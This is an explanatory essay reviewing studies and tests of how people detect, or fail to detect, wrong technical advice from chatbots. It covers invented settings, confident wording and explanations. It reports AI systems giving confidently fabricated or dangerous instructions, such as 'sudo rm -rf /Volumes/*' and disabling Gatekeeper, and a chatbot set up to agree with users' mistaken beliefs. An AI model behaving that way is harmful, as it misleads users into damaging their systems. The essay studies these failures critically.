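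A different group of 34 adults, aged 63 to 91, then judged whether they could follow the solutions. They answered "yes" in 81.6% of cases and "maybe" in another 13.1%. Their median confidence in following the steps was 5 out of 5, and their median rating for ease was 4. The paper's headline figure of 94.7% "highly actionable" is the sum of the "yes" and "maybe" answers.

These participants saw only solutions that the researchers had already rated correct, so their ratings don't show whether they could have spotted the wrong ones or would have found them harder to follow. A difference in readability is unlikely, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for a single clear, simple solution every time. The instructions also told the model to answer only if it was at least 90% confident, but many of its solutions were still not correct.

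Sharifi and colleagues did not ask older adults to judge the rephrased questions either, partly because, they say, people who had trouble describing a problem would probably also have trouble judging a better description of it. The tests ran between December 2024 and March 2025, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The participants reported moderate to high skill with mobile devices, and those with more skill felt more able to follow the solutions.

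### Correct steps around a false one

An answer that begins well gives the reader a reason to trust the rest. Oakley asked Google's AI how to remove "com.apple.macl", a hidden label that macOS attaches to files and that can block people from opening or saving them. The AI correctly named the command for removing such labels and warned that a Mac security feature often protects this one. It then recommended the command anyway, without dealing with the protection, and suggested an irrelevant change to Terminal's access rights. Oakley found that its other answers also began well and got worse.

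The steps that a non-expert can confirm are usually the common ones, such as how to open Terminal or where to find the Apple menu. Models are also more likely to get common steps right. So although it is reasonable to trust a source more after it has been right several times, success with the first five steps is weak evidence that an obscure setting in step six is correct.

Long lists can also hide a dangerous step among harmless ones. In *Don't blindly follow AI instructions*, a blogger at odd.blog describes asking Perplexity, an AI search service, how to share a backup drive between two Macs. Its seventh suggestion was to clean up "stale mount points" with the command "sudo rm -rf /Volumes/*". The command is real, and it deletes everything in the folder through which a Mac reaches its connected drives, which could include the backups he was trying to share. He noticed the danger because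 he knew what "rm -rf" does, but the description sounds like routine cleanup to someone who doesn't.

### The cost of checking

The usual advice is to check everything. Oakley recommends comparing each suggestion with authoritative sources before trying it, but adds that this "surely removes much or all of its value". In The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025), he advises never running a Terminal command unless a reputable source explains it fully and you understand exactly what it does. This is good advice, but anyone who could follow it without help would already have some expertise. He had made the same point more bluntly after an earlier test of ChatGPT, writing "Only ask ChatGPT if you already know the correct answer" in The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2024).

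If looking up a name takes two minutes, then with the table's illustrative numbers, a novice who checks all 12 names in an answer spends 24 minutes per answer and finds one invention for about every 50 minutes of checking, on average. An expert who checks only unfamiliar names spends about three minutes looking up one or two per answer and still catches 90% of the inventions. A novice who checked only the odd-looking names would catch just 10%.

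Each check probably also takes the novice longer, because he has to find the right manual and understand it. The chatbot's link may not help, since the link for the permissions answer led to support content from 2011.

### Why trying the advice is a weak test

Many people will skip the checking and see whether the advice works. What they learn from this depends on how it fails.

An error message is the most useful outcome. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT told Oakley to clear the NVRAM, a small memory that stores startup settings, on an M2 Mac by entering "nvram -c". The command normally returns an error on these Macs and, according to Apple's support pages, they don't need this reset. The error shows that something went wrong, but not whether the fault lies with the advice, the typing or the Mac. A user who blames his own typing may keep trying variations of a command that could never have worked.

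A silent failure produces no error message, so the user believes the instruction worked. The clearest case is in Oakley's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?* (The Eclectic Light Company), based on tests from March 2026. ChatGPT offered to show whether macOS had ever detected malware on his Mac, using "Apple's internal security logs". Oakley says no such logs exist. The commands search the Mac's general log, which records all kinds of activity.

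One command searched that log for the text "remediat" over the past 365 days. ChatGPT said that if nothing printed, the Mac had removed no malware in the last year. But Macs delete old log entries. Oakley found that even the Mac with his longest records had full entries for only the past four days, with partial ones from a few weeks earlier.

Suppose, for illustration, that a log keeps everything for ten days and that the Mac removed some malware on a random day in the past year. A search of the log has a 10 in 365 chance, or about 3%, of finding the removal. It will print nothing about 97% of the time if there was malware and 100% of the time if there was none, so an empty result is almost no evidence either way, even though it looks to the user like a sign that there was no malware.

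A command can also mislead by printing what the user expects. ChatGPT suggested another command to confirm that XProtect, Apple's built-in malware protection, was up to date, and said the user should see recent updates with names such as "XProtectPayloads". Those names appeared, but without dates or version numbers, so the user could not tell whether any update was recent. On one older Mac the command produced 6,528 such lines. Oakley, an expert who knew what to look for in the output, concluded that none of the five procedures did what ChatGPT claimed.

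Sometimes the problem goes away for another reason. Both the permissions answer and the "stale mount points" suggestion included restarting the Mac afterwards, and a restart alone clears many temporary faults. If the fault disappears, the user will probably credit the command that came before the restart, and may then reuse it or recommend it to a friend.

Damage can also appear long after the user has forgotten the advice. Oakley asked Google's AI how to run an unsigned app, one without the digital signature that macOS uses to check software. The AI ended by recommending "sudo spctl --master-disable", which turns off the XProtect and Gatekeeper checks that screen new apps. Macs with Apple's own chips still refuse to run unsigned code. The user sees that the app won't open and tries something else, but the checks stay off. If malware gets in months later, he has little reason to connect it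 with the failed attempt.

Errors in backup advice take the longest to show. In 2024, Oakley got steps from ChatGPT for making a bootable backup, a copy from which a Mac can start up, along with a promise of "peace of mind in case of system failures or data loss". He judged the advice "spectacularly wrong" and pointed out that the makers of a well-known backup program do not recommend such copies as a backup strategy. A user who trusted the advice might not discover the error until the original disk failed.

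### Asking the same model to confirm

Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is quick and requires no technical knowledge, but the reply is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same model that produced the name, with the same training and the same gaps. Within one conversation, the model also continues from its earlier answer, which presents the name as real. A new conversation removes that answer, but the user still has to type the name to ask about it, and most models in *Refusing the Impossible* responded as if a false package name in the question were real.

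Follow-up questions did not reliably help MacMost's presenter either. He asked ChatGPT how to show columns such as duration and dimensions in a list of files. The real solution is to give the folder a particular name, such as "Movies" or "Pictures". When he asked further questions, ChatGPT still missed this and invented a movies or music "template".

In another conversation, he said that the Mac had no way to show the time in the Dock, the row of icons on the screen, and asked where else he could see it. ChatGPT accepted the false premise until he pointed out that the Clock app's icon shows the time there. It then answered "Correct!" but defended its earlier reply by saying that the menu bar clock could not go in the Dock, which he had never asked about. These are single conversations, so they can't show how often models confirm their own errors.

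Suppose a model confirms 98% of real names and 80% of the names it invented (illustrative figures again). Given 1,000 names, 40 of them invented, it would confirm about 941 real names and 32 invented ones, so a confirmed name would still have a 3.3% chance of being false, down from 4%. If each further reply were independent, ten confirmations in a row would reduce the chance to about 0.5%. But if the model repeats the same mistake every time, the later confirmations add no information. A second chatbot is only partly independent, because different models invent some of the same names.

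A "no" is more useful than a "yes". With the same figures, the model would reject 8 of the 40 invented names and about 19 of the 960 real ones, so a rejected name would have a 30% chance of being false, which is a good reason to look it up. Oakley also warns that Google's AI gives different answers to the same question, even when it is worded identically. If two replies name different settings for the same job, one of them may be wrong, but the user still needs another source to find out which.

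## How well do people detect wrong technical advice when tested?

In experiments, people have caught from a quarter to more than nine-tenths of a language model's errors. The figures vary partly because participants were given different tasks. In some studies, they only judged whether an answer was right. In others, they used the advice to complete a task, which is closer to asking a chatbot how to fix a broken printer.

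### Errors caught and good answers rejected

A test of detection needs to measure both the share of wrong answers that people reject and the share of correct answers that they reject. The first measure alone can make people look skilled even if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who rejects every answer will catch every error but get no help from the chatbot.

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students to each judge four solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had written for multiple-choice physics questions. Two of the solutions were wrong. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism.

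| | Students rejected it | Students accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong solutions (76 judgments) | 70 (92.1%) | 6 (7.9%) |
| Correct solutions (76 judgments) | 16 (21.1%) | 60 (78.9%) |

One simple way to combine the numbers is to subtract the second rejection rate from the first, which gives 92.1 − 21.1 = 71 percentage points. Someone who guesses would score about zero, however suspicious they were, because they would reject right and wrong solutions equally often. These students could clearly tell the difference, and they made more mistakes by doubting good solutions than by believing bad ones. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its counts and its discussion agree.)

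Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" such errors. That seems harsh for a group that caught 92% of them, although two wrong solutions are too few to be sure. More worryingly, most students felt highly confident regardless of whether their judgment was right, including several who accepted a wrong solution.

Half of the solutions in this test were wrong, which is probably a higher share than most users encounter. If only 40 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, and people rejected correct and wrong answers at the same rates as the students did, they would catch about 37 errors but also reject about 203 correct answers, more than five for each error caught. People who rarely saw an error would probably become less suspicious and accept more answers, both correct and wrong.

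A student can also check a physics solution by working through the problem, but readers often can't check technical advice this way, because nobody can work out from first principles whether a setting exists. Asking GPT-5.1 again would not have helped much with these two physics questions, because it chose the same wrong answers in most of 100 attempts.

### Early tests with code and office software

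In an early test, the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, answered 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow and made errors in 52% of its answers. Twelve people with programming experience, most of them students, then judged some of these answers alongside answers from human programmers. They overlooked the errors in 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers.

The participants had good conditions for catching errors. They could run the code, read documentation and search the web, but they could not use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and answered about five questions each. They preferred the human answer about 65% of the time, but 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

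The 39% is a rough figure because it comes from only 12 participants and eight questions. It also covers only wrong answers, so it does not show how often the participants rejected correct ones. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its error rate is only of historical interest.

People who follow menu instructions in an office program cannot run a test in the same way. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) observed 16 people doing tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline or predicting sales from income. None was an expert in AI, and about half used the two programs frequently. Each used two assistants based on GPT-4, a plain one and one that could draw on the software's documentation and suggested better ways to word a question.

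No participant finished a task, and on average they completed 35% to 55% of the steps, depending on the program and the assistant. The researchers rated the plain assistant's PowerPoint help as 37.5% accurate on average, and the improved assistant's as 64.4% accurate. Yet 8 of the 16 participants considered the plain assistant's PowerPoint help accurate, and 12 said the same of the improved assistant's.

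Khurana and colleagues conclude that users could not recognise which assistant was more accurate, because the difference between 8 and 12 was not statistically significant. But with so few participants, a test could easily miss a real difference, and the difference was in the expected direction. On PowerPoint, 14 participants trusted the improved assistant and only 4 the plain one. Participants therefore seem to have had some sense of which assistant was better, but half still accepted help that was mostly wrong.

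The study also recorded an invented menu item. One participant asked how to make a shape move in something like a zigzag. The plain assistant gave sensible steps for inserting a shape, opening the Animations tab and choosing More Motion Paths, but then told the participant to scroll down and select "zigzag", an option that did not exist in the program. The participant could not find it but kept trusting the assistant, and later said, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI."

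When the instructions were wrong, 10 of the 16 participants could not match them to anything in the program, and many took this as a sign of their own inexperience. Six suspected that the assistant had a different version of the software in mind, a reasonable guess because menus change. Only three recognised that a language model can give false information.

Participants also had trouble finding options that did exist. Some asked for screenshots because they could not find the right menu from correct instructions. If a person often fails to find real buttons, failing to find another is weak evidence that the assistant invented it.

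### Small fabrications and a general warning

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues examined how the size of a fabrication affects whether people notice it. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, with a subtle fabrication, and with an obvious one. One question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The correct answer was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet, and the obvious one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies kept the colour secret.

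The researchers recruited 419 people in the United States. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each type, from 1 to 5. For 212 people, every answer came with the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw no warning.

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
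| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Participants rated the subtle fabrications lower than the correct answers, so they noticed something. But they rarely rated a fabrication low enough to reject it, and the average rating for fabrications stayed above the midpoint of 3 even with the warning.

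Both groups together recognised 72.3% of the correct answers as correct. They did not recognise the other 27.7%, which is close to the 28.6% of subtle fabrications they detected. The true difference in rejection rates may be larger, because some of that 27.7% may be answers people rated in the middle of the scale instead of rejecting. Still, reporting only the errors caught would hide how often people also doubted correct answers.

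The warning raised detection slightly, by 6.5 percentage points for subtle fabrications and 9 for obvious ones. It did not significantly change ratings of correct answers, though a general warning could easily have made people doubt those too. People who saw the warning disliked false answers more often than people who didn't, but were as likely to click "like" or "share".

The same warning appeared beside every answer, so people could not use it to tell which ones were wrong. Any improvement had to come from what they already knew or could reason out. Nahar and colleagues similarly argue that being more motivated to find errors helps only people with enough ability or prior knowledge. When asked how they had recognised fabrications, 71% of participants mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% logical errors, and 58% a lack of common sense.

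Common sense helps people reject a claim that the sun is neon green, but it is much less useful for spotting an invented password setting such as "check_userpass". Invented technical names are more like the study's subtle fabrications, since they change one small detail in an otherwise ordinary answer. The warning may therefore help less with technical advice than it did here, though the study did not test this. The typical participant also finished the survey in about 16 minutes, or less than a minute per answer, which left little time to look anything up.

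### Doubting the advice and following it anyway

People can notice that advice is wrong and still follow it. In an experiment reported in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people that they were testing a new security chatbot. The participants knew Windows but were not security professionals. They had to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up at home, and they could consult only the chatbot.

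The five tasks covered passwords, antivirus software, the firewall, disk encryption and the automatic screen lock. Participants did not know that the chatbot would switch to bad advice for the last two tasks. The bad advice included choosing a password of three or four characters, turning off the screen lock and running several antivirus programs at once. The task order varied so that, across participants, the chatbot gave both good and bad advice on each topic.

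Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks. (The paper also says that eight people followed all of it and four followed some of it, which would make at least 20 tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain.) Whether they trusted the chatbot depended a great deal on the topic:

| Topic of the bad advice | Participants who trusted the chatbot | Participants who distrusted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
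| Antivirus | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | 3 | 3 |
| Password | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | 1 | 5 |

People can see why an unlocked screen is risky without knowing much about computers. Advice to run two antivirus programs is harder to recognize as wrong because two sound safer than one, and one participant called the idea "a smart move". Lit and colleagues argue that participants judged advice by whether the reason for it made sense to them. This strategy works only when readers have a reason to judge and can see what is wrong with it, so it doesn't help with an invented setting name, which gives them no argument to assess.

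Distrust did not always protect people. Four participants gave the chatbot very low trust ratings, which alone would suggest caution, but still completed the task its way. One followed the firewall instructions because of inexperience with firewalls, despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another repeatedly asked for better reasons for the password advice, got none, and then made a password from the names of a person and a pet.

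Some trust ratings had little to do with the quality of the advice. One participant said they would never have turned off the screen lock, but they trusted the chatbot more after that task, apparently because its directions to the setting were correct. Another, who had not noticed that the firewall advice was bad, lost all trust in the chatbot after trying to follow its directions in the wrong program.

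In a three-person pilot study, people also trusted the chatbot less after it sent them to the wrong side of the screen. By contrast, many of the PowerPoint and Excel users in Khurana and colleagues' study blamed themselves when they could not find a menu item. Both studies are too small to show which reaction is more common. Users who look for an invented menu item at least have a chance to notice a problem. Directions that lead smoothly to a bad setting give no such sign, and may even make the chatbot seem more reliable.

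It is harder to measure how often these participants wrongly doubted good advice. They distrusted the chatbot in 8 of the 42 rated tasks in which it was supposed to give good advice, but their distrust was sometimes justified. The chatbot told some of them that a delay of up to 30 minutes before the screen locked might be convenient, and five of the eight distrustful ratings came from the screen-lock task. It also told some participants that they could have two antivirus programs if they used one only for manual scans, and none of them questioned this.

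The participants knew that researchers were observing them, and they had a reason to obey the chatbot, since it supposedly came from their employer. Lit and colleagues also cite a field study in which people used a security assistant for several days. Better instructions to the underlying model made the assistant's advice more effective. But that study was about helpful advice, so it does not show how many users would have noticed harmful advice.

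### When the chatbot agrees with a mistake

Sometimes the user has the wrong idea first and the chatbot confirms it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. The students had to fix two short programs that trained models, one to predict people's income and the other to predict the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted mistakes.

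The students used a different chatbot for each program, and both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. One had instructions to support the user's beliefs, even wrong ones. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistaken ideas. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and nobody told them that the chatbots behaved differently.

The researchers scored the repaired programs on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching a version with all four mistakes fixed. Students averaged 49% with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the agreeable one. Scores varied widely among students, but a difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.003).

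Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots at about the same rate, and they relied on both about equally often. They did worse with the agreeable chatbot because more of the advice they relied on was unhelpful. One student asked a misguided question and received code for an irrelevant fix. The code would not run, and the error messages drew the student's attention away from the bad idea behind it. The student spent several rounds trying to repair the code and never questioned whether it was needed. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

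In interviews, 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Twelve of them saw no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting. Students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, but they reported that their programs improved less with the agreeable one and felt that it gave them fewer alternative ideas. Several attributed these effects to how they had asked their questions.

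One student with a wrong theory about the program made the opposite mistake and dismissed the chatbot's correct explanation of the problem. The student later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had kept giving the right answer.

This experiment is more relevant to wrong diagnoses than to invented names, because code can be valid and still solve the wrong problem. The researchers also made agreement more likely by asking students to write down their theories before they started, because open questions in the pilot had given the agreeable chatbot little to agree with. A user who asks "Why is my Wi-Fi slow?" may therefore be at less risk than one who asks "How do I fix my faulty router?"

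### Does expertise protect people?

The engineering students, who had studied the subject, caught 92% of errors, while the general public in the study by Nahar and colleagues caught between a quarter and just over half. The questions, errors and scoring also differed, so these results don't show that knowledge made the difference. None of the studies in this section gave the same wrong technical advice to both experts and novices.

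The most direct comparison comes from one participant in the security experiment by Lit and colleagues, who distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs because it contradicted what they had learned before. In the next task, they followed bad advice about firewalls, which they had no experience with. One case proves little, but the participant's general caution was the same in both tasks and only their knowledge differed. This suggests that knowledge of the particular topic protects people, rather than general caution.

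Two of the studies looked for a statistical link between knowledge and detection, and neither found one. In the Stack Overflow test, six of the 12 participants said they had missed errors because they lacked expertise, but participants' familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to the errors they overlooked. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice that a chatbot was too agreeable.

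These results are weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. All 12 participants in the first study had programming backgrounds, so there were no non-programmers to compare them with. All 24 in the second were relative beginners, so that study could not show whether long experience helps. Noticing that a chatbot agrees too much is also a different skill from noticing that its advice is wrong.

Khurana and colleagues studied both frequent and occasional users of PowerPoint and Excel. They saw no significant individual differences, but they did not design the study to compare the groups. The occasional users' comments suggest that inexperience made it harder for them to tell a bad instruction from their own mistake. Lit and colleagues excluded security professionals, so their study can't show how many professionals would have caught what untrained people missed.

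The evidence is mixed on whether experience with chatbots, as opposed to knowledge of the subject, helps people detect wrong advice. Among the engineering students, those who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36, p = 0.025), but this may be because students who struggle with physics have more reason to ask an AI for help. Students who felt more confident about spotting errors also tended to do worse, though that result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.066). In the machine-learning experiment, however, the agreeable chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots heavily.

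Knowing how language models work may make people more careful. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The 46 who said they understood how these models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for the 69 who said they didn't or were unsure.

That difference is small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also depends on how well the students judged their own understanding. Computer science students, who might be expected to know more about language models, trusted ChatGPT slightly more than other students did, though this difference could easily be chance. The difference between frequent and infrequent users was larger (3.43 against 2.85).

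The survey measured how much the students trusted ChatGPT, but not what they did with its advice. One student Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed said he had begun to trust it for finding information, but then he looked up the references it gave him and found that they did not exist.

People without relevant knowledge may rely on a feeling that something is wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. More than half of that group said they had recognised the hallucinations by the poor quality of the content, and 5% by intuition or common sense.

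Ryser and colleagues add intuition to the list of factors that shape trust in language models. But this finding rests on only about six people, 5% of that group, and the survey did not test whether their intuition was right. The survey also could only count errors that people had noticed. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". A user who followed an invented instruction and saw no error message would have had nothing to report.

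About half of the users (49%) said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the answers completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when they had to be correct. This rule is sensible for someone who can judge the consequences of an error, but a person who has never configured a firewall may not know whether a wrong setting is a minor nuisance or a serious risk.

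## How does trust respond to confident wording and explanations?

People who cannot judge advice often judge the adviser instead, and the adviser's apparent confidence is one of the easiest things to notice. Psychologists studied this habit with human advisers long before chatbots existed.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate, fairly well-calibrated estimates, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. "Making extreme likelihood judgments is impressive to others," Stone said when Wake Forest University (2001) announced the research.

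People assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often, which Price and Stone call the confidence heuristic. In the third experiment, confidence even influenced how many correct predictions students thought an adviser had made. Suppose one adviser gives a stock a 60% chance of rising, another gives it 95%, and the stock rises. Both thought a rise was more likely than not, but people may remember only the second as having been right.

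Trusting confident advice often works. A colleague who has changed a setting many times will usually name it at once, while one who has never seen it will hesitate. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that confidence and accuracy went together in many earlier studies of advice, so it may have been rational to follow the more confident adviser. This heuristic fails when a source sounds equally sure of real and invented names.

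### How confident advisers lose credit

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one of the experiments, as described in The Psychologist, participants at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

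MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by saying that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they learn how well it matches accuracy. The confident witness's mistake in the experiment was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the witness could be sure and wrong.

This correction depends on people finding out about the error. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then could revise their guesses after a fictional adviser named a ten-pound range. In the first experiment, confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Some advisers of each type were right about the first five photographs, and others were wrong.

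The 184 participants in that experiment learned the true weight after each of those photographs. Advisers who had been wrong received an average credibility rating of 2.23 out of 5 if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had not. Among advisers who had been right, the confident ones received slightly higher ratings (4.00 against 3.67).

In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied the feedback. One group learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, another learned nothing, and a third could give up a lottery ticket for a $100 prize to find out. The researchers measured persuasion as how far people moved towards the adviser's guess, as a share of the gap between that guess and their own. Someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 180 and changed the guess to 177 would score 0.9.

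| Feedback about the adviser | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by unconfident advisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, accurate and inaccurate advisers were almost equally persuasive (0.77 and 0.79). Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback was for sale, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. People whose adviser was confident but wrong were therefore less likely to buy the feedback that could have shown them the error.

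Technical advice often resembles the conditions where feedback was missing or costly. An administrator who adds "check_userpass" to a password file sees no error message, and looking the name up takes time. A silent failure may be worse than no feedback, because the user may take the lack of an error as a sign that the chatbot was right. Even a visible failure does not always correct the user's trust, since many of the PowerPoint and Excel users in the study by Khurana and colleagues blamed themselves.

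Guessing weights is an artificial task, and participants in the first experiment had a good reason to defer, because they believed the adviser had seen a full-body picture. But many users also believe a chatbot knows more than they do.

### What people hear in a model's wording

The opening words of a model's answer can change whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), only 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

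*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal probabilities. In two experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

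In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default. Their confidence in the answers matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own probabilities did. Steyvers and colleagues measured this mismatch as calibration error. They grouped answers by confidence level, took the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 45% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 percentage points.

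For multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from people trusting the models' answers too much. This effect may differ in size in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, and people may have expected them to do better.

The researchers also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people's ratings scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached the reader.

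In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that differed in wording and length. The researchers prompted the models to use the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence in the answers rose with each step. People also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them recognise correct answers. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a level of certainty, in about nine words. People scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long version and 0.57 with the shortest.

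Length should matter at least as much in technical advice, where a chatbot may surround an invented command with paragraphs about what it does, though this is an extrapolation because none of the questions in this study asked for instructions. The models are also old, but the experiment is mainly about readers, who have not changed as much as the models have.

These answers opened with first-person hedges, such as "I am not sure", and some also contained impersonal ones, such as "further research may be required to confirm this". The experiment varied how much doubt an answer expressed, but not which form the doubt took. Another 2024 experiment, "I'm Not Sure, But..." by Kim, Liao and colleagues, also examined how a model's expressions of uncertainty affect reliance and trust. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* as evidence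 that people adjust their reliance to how confident a model appears. In technical help, an impersonal hedge might be "this option may not exist in older versions", which sounds less like an admission of ignorance but tells the user what to check.

### Confident wording in other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether phrases expressing confidence or doubt have the same effect outside English. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, participants saw only the beginning of the model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

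The researchers separately had three models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each language, and measured how often answers with strong expressions of certainty were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the share of people who relied on strong wording, and called the result the overreliance risk. The figures for GPT-4o were:

| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
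| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

Nobody observed people relying on wrong answers at these rates. The two numbers come from different questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on strong wording equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. That assumption is reasonable when people see only the first few words, but less so when they can read the whole answer. The risk applies only to strongly worded answers.

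GPT-4o used weak expressions, such as "I think", in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more than in English. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not have made Japanese users more careful. Speakers of Japanese hedge more in ordinary conversation and may therefore treat a hedge as normal politeness rather than a sign of doubt.

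Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on statements that express certainty. Most technical instructions are plain statements, such as "Open Settings and turn on Stable Mode", so the confidence heuristic can lead people to trust a chatbot's instructions even when it doesn't express certainty.

### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

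An explanation could help a reader find the flaw in an answer or just make the answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to separate these effects by choosing problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

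The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Two groups also saw the model's "reasoning trace" (the text it generates before answering), either in full or as a summary. The other two groups saw an explanation that another model had written afterwards, which either argued that the answer was right or gave arguments on both sides.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The fourth column below shows the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, which measures how well people told the two apart.

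| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |

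Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve their judgment. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. People distinguished right from wrong answers as well with the full reasoning trace as with the two-sided explanation. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

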